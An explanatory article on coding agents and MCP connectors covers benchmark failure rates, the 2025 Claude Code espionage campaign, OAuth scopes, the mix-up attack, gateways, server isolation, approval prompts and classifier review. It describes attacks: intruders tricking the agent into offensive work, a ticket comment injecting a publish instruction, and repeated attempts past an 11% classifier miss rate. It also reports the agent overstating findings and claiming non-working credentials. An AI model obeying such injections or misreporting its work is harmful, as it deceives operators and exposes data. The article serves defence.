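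Under the same assumption, Sonnet 4.5's result on Toolathlon corresponds to a success rate of about 95.4% per turn, and Opus 5's to about 99.1%. A gain of less than four points per turn would double the share of finished tasks.

But steps are not independent, and agents can correct mistakes. If an agent fixes half of its errors, a 2% error rate per step effectively becomes 1%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%. Correction works best when a mistake produces an error message, as the broken test code did in the Hugging Face task. The missing images produced no message, so nothing prompted the agent to look again. In OSWorld 2.0, agents used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors.

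Mistakes also cluster. An agent that misunderstands the request will probably get every later step wrong, and it may make the same mistake each time it tries. If Opus 5 had the same 80.6% chance of success on every run of every Toolathlon task, it would solve about 52% of the tasks three times in a row. It actually solved 73%, because it nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others.

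Length alone is therefore a poor predictor of failure. Li and colleagues sorted their tasks into three groups by the average number of turns the models took. Models generally succeeded less often in the longer groups, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both did better on the longest group than on the middle one. On OSWorld 2.0, however, where tasks are many times longer, full completion falls almost to zero for the longest workflows, though partial scores stay high.

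### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case outside benchmarks of a coding agent doing another occupation's work is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how intruders used Claude Code to attack around 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. The intruders had connected Claude Code to security tools, partly through MCP, and had told the model that it was doing legitimate defensive testing.

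Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions. The estimate doesn't measure how much the people contributed, because one human decision can determine the purpose of thousands of routine requests made by an agent.

The agent also made mistakes that a benchmark checker would have caught. According to Anthropic, it overstated its findings, reported having credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

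Several outside security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders check it, and some researchers questioned whether the agent did much that existing automated tools couldn't. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its product appear capable. The case is good evidence that people can direct a coding agent through work its makers never intended, but much weaker evidence of how well the agent did that work.

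## How organisations limit what a connected session may do

A company that connects an agent to its project tracker usually wants to allow some actions there and block others. The tracker can enforce some of these limits through the access tokens it accepts, regardless of what the model does. The company has to set the other limits, because the tracker has no information about the agent's mailbox, its shell or the websites it can publish to.

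### One token, from sign-in to refusal

Suppose the tracker for ticket AUTH-42 runs a remote MCP server, and a developer asks the agent to read the ticket, fix the bug and close the ticket. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the agent gets permission. The method builds on OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

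The client first contacts the tracker without a token. The tracker rejects the request and replies with the scope needed for reading, such as issues:read, and the location of a file about the server. That file identifies the *authorization server*, which signs users in and issues tokens for the tracker. The authorization server may be part of the tracker or a separate service.

The client then opens the sign-in page in the developer's browser. Its request includes the tracker's address, so that the token will work only there. It also includes a value derived from a secret the client has just generated. The developer logs in and agrees to let the agent read issues. The browser passes a temporary code back to the client, which exchanges it for a token by presenting the secret. Somebody who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

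From then on, the client attaches the token to every request. Before returning the ticket, the tracker has to check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this tracker.

After fixing the bug, the model calls a tool named close_ticket. The token permits only reading, so the tracker refuses with a message like this one:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
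  scope="issues:write",
  resource_metadata="[address of the file about the tracker]"
```

The client can respond with *step-up authorization*, adding issues:write to the scopes it requested earlier and sending the developer back to the sign-in page to approve them all. If the developer agrees, the client gets a new token and repeats the call; otherwise the ticket stays open.

As at PocketOS, the session ends up with access it didn't have at the start, but here a person knows about the extension because the agent had to ask for it.

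The method is weaker in practice than the example suggests. If the tracker's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client asks for every scope listed in the tracker's file. The file should list only the scopes that basic use requires, but a careless operator may list them all, and the developer is then asked for full access at the first sign-in.

Step-up also only adds permissions. Once the developer grants issues:write so that the agent can close one ticket, the token presumably lets it close any ticket the developer could. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call goes through because the user granted administrator rights three hours earlier, when connecting the server. MCP has no standard way for a server to require a person to confirm an action the token already permits. A server can send the user a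 question through elicitation, but, as with Supabase's planned confirmations, it can't verify whether a person answered.

Local servers don't use this method. They take their credentials from the environment in which they start. The credential is often a token that somebody pasted into a settings file. Nobody sees a consent page for such a token, and its scopes may be far wider than the task requires.

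### The six authorization changes of July 2026

The July revision made six changes to authorization. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that none of them is a new idea and that the core of the system is older. The rule that tokens must be tied to one server dates from mid-2025, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*.

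That older rule probably prevents more harm than any of the six changes. Suppose the developer also connects a malicious note-taking server, which receives a token with every request. If it sends that token to the tracker, the tracker must reject it because the authorization server issued it for the note-taking server. Even a legitimate server may not pass a client's token on to another service, and needs a separate token to call one. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this protection works only where the authorization server can tie tokens to a specific server.

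The most important July change addresses the *mix-up attack*. The attacker runs the malicious note-taking server and its authorization server. When the developer connects to the note-taking server, the attacker's sign-in page redirects the browser to the tracker's real one. The developer signs in there, and the tracker's authorization server sends the client a genuine code. The client still treats the code as coming from the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the code and its secret there. The attacker can then exchange them for a token to the tracker.

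Clients must now check which server issued the authorization code. The client records the authorization server it expects before opening the browser, then compares it with the issuer named in the reply. In the attack, the reply names the tracker's authorization server instead of the attacker's, so the client stops. The protocol's maintainers consider this attack more common with MCP because one client often connects to many servers.

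The fix still has a gap because authorization servers "SHOULD" include their name in the reply but don't have to. If the reply has no name and the server hasn't announced that it includes one, the client proceeds anyway. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

Another change requires a client to use separate credentials to identify itself to each authorization server, and to register again if a service moves to a new authorization server. This makes it harder for credentials from one service to end up at another.

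The remaining four changes mostly help legitimate programs work together. Clients must state whether they are web or desktop applications when they register automatically, because some authorization servers treated every client as a website and rejected desktop programs. The other three clarify where to find a server's description, how scopes add up during step-up, and how a client asks for a *refresh token*, which lets it get new access tokens without another sign-in. Tabata connects refresh tokens with agents that keep working long after the user has left. The tokens are convenient for such agents, but they also mean that access can continue after the user has stopped paying attention.

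None of the six changes would have prevented the Pacman leak, in which every call Claude made was within its owner's rights. They also do little about stolen tokens. A thief who finds the tracker's token in a log can present it to the tracker, which will accept it as valid. The main protection is to make tokens expire quickly.

### Requirements and advice

Even a "MUST" in the specification applies only to programs that claim to follow it. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a remote server with no login can still comply with the protocol. Companies that want a login have to require it themselves.

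The government guidance on how to think about an agent's access is also advisory. Neither IMDA's framework in Singapore nor David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is law. David C's advice to assume the worst is stricter than anything in the authorization specification, because it applies to the whole agent rather than to one connection. A company can make such advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts.

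### Permissions that no single token covers

Suppose the agent has one token that lets it read the issue tracker and another that lets it publish pages on the company's public website. Each token grants only the access the developer's work requires. If a stranger comments on a ticket telling the agent to publish a list of unfixed security bugs, and the agent does so, both services receive requests that the tokens permit. Neither service can detect that the agent is publishing data it read from the tracker.

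This is another case of the lethal trifecta. Narrowing the scopes on either token enough to prevent it would also prevent the work. The tracker's authorization server can't add a condition such as "read issues, but only in sessions that can't publish", because it has no information about the other connections. The host has that information, so a rule about combinations has to come from the host or from another component that can inspect the calls to both services.

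### The exposure of customer data at Asana

A token also can't protect data if the service behind it is faulty. Asana, a project management software company, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. It disclosed in a later quarterly report that a flaw in the feature may have made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature.

The report doesn't explain the cause. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to its customers, Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. It told customers on 16 June. The bug appears to have been present from the release, which would mean it existed for about five weeks. The data at risk included projects, teams and tasks. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) also lists comments and uploaded files, and reports that about 1,000 customers were affected.

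UpGuard found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another company's data, and Asana stressed that there had been no attack. The 1,000 is therefore best read as the number of customers whose data other users could have reached, not the number known to have been harmed.

A customer could have handled its tokens correctly and still had its data exposed. The sign-in identifies the caller and the scopes limit what kinds of action the caller may take, but the service must also return only records that belong to the caller's company. Any web service with many customers has this duty, and services were failing at it long before MCP. But an MCP server is often a new route to existing data, and its developers may have to reproduce checks that the website already makes.

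Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through MCP and delete anything that wasn't theirs. This is probably harder when an agent accessed the data than when a person did. The agent may have included another company's task in a summary without saying where it came from, and somebody may have forwarded that summary.

Asana reset every connection before restoring the server. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) notes that users had to reconnect by hand. This was inconvenient, but it let each company reconsider whether it wanted the connection.

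### Lists, gateways, isolation and review

A company can add its own limits to those the service enforces. The table compares the common ones. Approved-server lists and gateways appear separately because a company can use either without the other.

| Limit | What it can stop | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-server list | Connections to servers that nobody has reviewed | Misuse of an approved server, or a flaw in one | Reviewing servers and answering requests |
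| Central gateway | Chosen tool calls, for all users at once | Calls that take another route | One system holds the keys to many services |
| Isolation of local servers | A server opening files or addresses outside its policy | Harmful actions within the policy | A policy for each server |
| Approval prompts | Actions that a person recognises as harmful | Actions that people approve without reading | Users' time and attention |
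| Automatic review | Most commands that look dangerous | Commands that the classifier misjudges | Some delay and some blocked harmless actions |

### Approved servers and central gateways

The simplest policy is a list of servers or clients that employees may use. The service can help enforce it. Asana, for example, lets a company's administrators block an MCP client, and an employee who tries to connect with a blocked client is given the option to send the administrator a request.

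A list of approved servers would have prevented some of the earlier problems. The deprecated GitHub server that agents kept installing would presumably not be on it. But a sensible administrator would approve Asana's own server and GitHub's official one, so the list would not have prevented the Asana exposure or the Pacman leak. Reviewing servers also takes work, and a review becomes outdated when a server adds tools or its dependencies change.

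A *gateway* is a server between a company's agents and the services they use. *MCP Security II*, an online lesson from learn-traeai.pages.dev, describes the usual arrangement. Employees sign in to the gateway, which issues its own tokens to their clients. Tokens for services such as the tracker and mail stay inside the gateway. This keeps powerful credentials off laptops, where an agent might find them through its shell. The company can also cut off an employee's access in one place.

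The July revision made gateways easier to build. Each request to a remote server now includes its method and tool name in headers, which a gateway can read without opening the message. A company could use a gateway to let every agent call get_ticket but not close_ticket, even if the tracker offers no read-only scope. The Model Context Protocol also requires servers to reject a request whose headers don't match its contents, so a client can't disguise one call as another.

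Calls to several services also pass through a gateway, so it could in principle apply a rule about combinations of calls, such as blocking publication after the agent has read a private ticket. It would have to identify which calls belong to the same session. The July revision removed the protocol's session identifiers, but it standardised the names of optional tracing labels that accompany a call from the host to the server and beyond. A gateway could use these labels to connect the calls, but the host supplies them, so the rule would be only as reliable as the host.

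A gateway concentrates risk, because a break-in could expose every service it holds tokens for and a fault could stop every agent in the company. It also can't inspect requests that don't go through it. An agent with a shell and a stored credential can contact the tracker directly, as AWS acknowledges for its own services. The company has to remove those credentials or block that route on the network for the gateway's rules to have much effect.

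### Isolating local servers with AgentBound

A gateway controls what agents request from servers, but does little to limit what a local server does on the user's machine. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's app permissions to these servers. Each server gets a *manifest*, a file listing what it may use, such as certain folders, network addresses or secrets. The server runs inside an enforcement program that blocks everything else. Neither the server's code nor the agent has to change.

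One of their examples is a server presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps. One function starts with Google's real address, then builds a different one from a list of numbers that stand for characters, and contacts that instead. Someone skimming the code or the tool descriptions could easily miss this. If the server's manifest permits only Google's address, the connection fails even if nobody notices the substitution.

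The same approach would probably have contained the flaw in Anthropic's Git server, which didn't restrict access to its configured folder. When limits are enforced outside the server, a missing check in its code does much less harm.

Bühler and colleagues collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and automatically generated manifests from their source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. Of the manifests whose developers replied, 80.9% were correct without changes. These developers also confirmed that the manifest format covered every kind of access their servers needed.

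An accuracy of 80.9% means that almost one manifest in five needs correction. If a manifest leaves out a permission the server needs, the server stops working and somebody notices, whereas extra access may go unnoticed for a long time because everything still works. The developers who answered the researchers' request may also not be typical.

Automatic generation can also fail with malicious servers. A tool that reads a server's code to work out what it uses might list the attacker's address as a requirement. Someone who knows what the server is for still has to question why, for example, a map service needs that address.

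In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most attacks and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent because a single model reply usually takes seconds. Upkeep is a bigger burden. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs configuring.

Bühler and colleagues state that a manifest can't prevent misuse of access that it permits. A mail server has to be able to send mail, and the manifest can't distinguish a wanted message from a leak. AgentBound also restricts only the servers. If a poisoned tool description leads the model to read a password file with the agent's own shell, the call bypasses the isolated server.

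### How people answer approval prompts

People can make judgements that can't be written into a manifest, such as whether a message should go to a particular customer, but only if they read the permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of all commands. A better test is to show people commands known to be dangerous.

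Hyrax reports such a test in an article about the change. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or had less to lose than people working on their own systems.

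The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts. That may be right, although people also reject plans simply because they prefer another solution, not because they see a danger. Still, a company that relies on human approval would probably do better to ask a few questions about whole tasks and serious actions than to ask about every command. But each approval then covers more, and a plan can't include an instruction that the agent only finds later in somebody's comment.

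### Automatic review in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through, while the testers let 910 through. The classifier's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Companies on the Enterprise plan, and those that use Claude through the API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, still have to turn auto mode on themselves. Anthropic reports that adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests with it. That may partly be because more active developers adopted it sooner, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their quality.

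These are a vendor's figures about its own product. The classifier's advantage over human testers is so large that an independent test would probably find it too, but the 89% may not apply to connectors. Hyrax describes the test cases as commands, and a command that deletes a folder is easier to recognise as dangerous than a call to update_record. Whether that call does harm depends on which record it changes and on the company's rules, and the classifier may not have information about either.

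An 11% miss rate also gives an attacker who can keep trying a good chance of success. If the misses were independent, an agent that attempted ten different dangerous commands would get at least one through about 69% of the time. Anthropic partly addresses this by having Claude Code eventually prompt the user when the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, but a command that gets through on the first attempt triggers no prompt.

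*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March announcement of the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments. The classifier can allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or if the classifier has too little information about the systems involved. It also sometimes blocks harmless actions, and may slightly increase cost and delay. Anthropic's advice seems right for any company that connects the agent to systems it can't easily restore.

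### Finding agents that nobody approved

These limits work only if the company knows about the agent. Canale and Soulis examined how a company might find agents that employees run without approval. They cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. In IBM's study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use.

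An agent is hard to recognise by its behaviour because a program that installs software packages also keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis call such a program the agent's *behavioural twin*. To distinguish them, a detector has to identify which service the program is connected to.

Agent Detector, a program for Windows computers, runs every hour. It compares connections with a catalogue of 184 addresses used by language-model services and looks for 39 known tools. It also checks settings files, installed software and Windows' records of which programs have run. It doesn't read conversations or block anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice that they have to acknowledge.

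Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs. The researchers say the test is too small to rank detectors, and it can't show how many real agents a company would find.

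Agent Detector can miss agents because of when it scans. Many services share the same internet addresses, so the program relies on a temporary record of the names the computer has looked up. This record lasts one to five minutes, but scans run only once an hour, so an agent that worked intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. The program also misses agents that run very briefly and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system within Windows that many programmers use. Cloud agents, which would include the version of ChatGPT Work in Willison's inventory, leave nothing on the laptop to find.

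Agent Detector also misses MCP servers declared in a project's own files, such as .mcp.json. It finds MCP servers by reading the settings files in the user's profile, where Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and others list the ones that the user has added. An administrator could therefore have a complete list of the servers that an employee added to Claude Code, yet miss one that a colleague or a stranger declared in a repository.

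Those are also the servers that the user is least likely to know about. A detector could search every project folder for such files, but this would take longer and turn up many servers that never start. A harness could find these servers more easily, since it reads the file and starts the server itself. If Claude Code reported each server to the employer as the server started, the employer could check it against the approved list, but only on machines where the employer already knew that Claude Code was running.
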